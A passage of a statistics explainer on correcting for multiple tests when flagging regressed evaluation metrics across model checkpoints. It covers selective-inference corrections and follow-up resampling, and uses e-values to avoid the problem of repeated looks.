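Testing inside the flagged categories requires a further correction. In an example from Benjamini and Bogomolov, an analyst has 100 families of ten true null hypotheses, selects only the families with at least one p-value below 0.05, and applies Bonferroni at 5% within each. On average, 12.2% of the selected families then contain a false rejection. With two hypotheses per family, the average rises to 50.6%.

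They solve this by multiplying the level within each flagged category by the share of categories flagged. If the developer flags R out of ten categories, each gets a level of 5% × R/10. Each flagged category has a weight of 1/R in the average error over flagged categories, so it contributes at most 5%/10, and the ten contributions add up to at most 5%. The proof assumes that the categories are independent, which may not be true of metrics from one model.

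If only one category is flagged, the level inside it is 0.5%, so BH's first threshold for its ten metrics is 0.0005. This is the same as BH's first threshold for the full list, so the developer usually learns which category regressed but not which metrics.

The guarantee also covers the average over categories rather than the combined list. Benjamini and Bogomolov describe 40 selected families (here, categories), of which 36 have one correct discovery each and four have ten discoveries each, half of them false. The average false share per family is 5%, but 20 of the 76 discoveries are false, or 26%. A developer who sends each category to a different team may prefer the per-category average, while one team checking every flag would care more about the false share of the combined list.

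### When the alarm sounds and the list is empty

If the pooled test raises an alarm but the follow-up tests flag no individual metric, the alarm may be false, or several metrics may have shifted by amounts too small to detect individually. To find out which, the developer can shortlist the metrics with the lowest p-values and collect new responses for them from checkpoints before and after the suspected change.

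At checkpoint 42 of the running example, each regressed metric has an expected gap of about 1.8. It has only a small chance of reaching the BH list, but about an 81% chance of ranking in the top 20. Suppose the developer then collects, for each of those 20 metrics, responses to 4,000 new prompts from before the change and another 4,000 from after it. A rise from 5% to 7% now produces an expected gap of about 3.8, which a one-sided Bonferroni test over 20 metrics detects about 83% of the time. Overall, the developer identifies about two thirds of the regressed metrics.

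This takes 160,000 responses. Retesting all 100 metrics with the same power would take about a million, partly because the correction for multiple tests would be stricter. A shorter list needs fewer responses but misses more regressions at the first step. With a shortlist of ten, the chance that a regressed metric is included falls to about 66%.

The final test should use only the new responses. The unchanged metrics on a shortlist of 20 have an average gap of about 1.5 in the old data, because the developer selected them for their large gaps. Including the old data would therefore make the test more likely to flag them by mistake. With only new responses, ordinary p-values are valid even though an alarm came first, so FDR control also holds among the runs that raised an alarm.

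If the developer takes all the new responses from one checkpoint on each side of a change, a random swing in either checkpoint could look like a regression. Spreading the prompts over several checkpoints reduces this risk, but if the change is recent, the developer may have to wait for more checkpoints.

If the first follow-up finds nothing, repeating it until something turns up would bring back the problem of repeated looks. To avoid this, the developer can either fix the number of rounds and divide the error level between them, or multiply e-values from successive rounds. Multiplying e-values also lets the developer move prompts towards the most suspicious metrics after each round. Halme and Koivunen discuss such adaptive sampling for monitors that can't observe every stream at once, and note that a good choice of streams can offset some of the delay caused by having less data.
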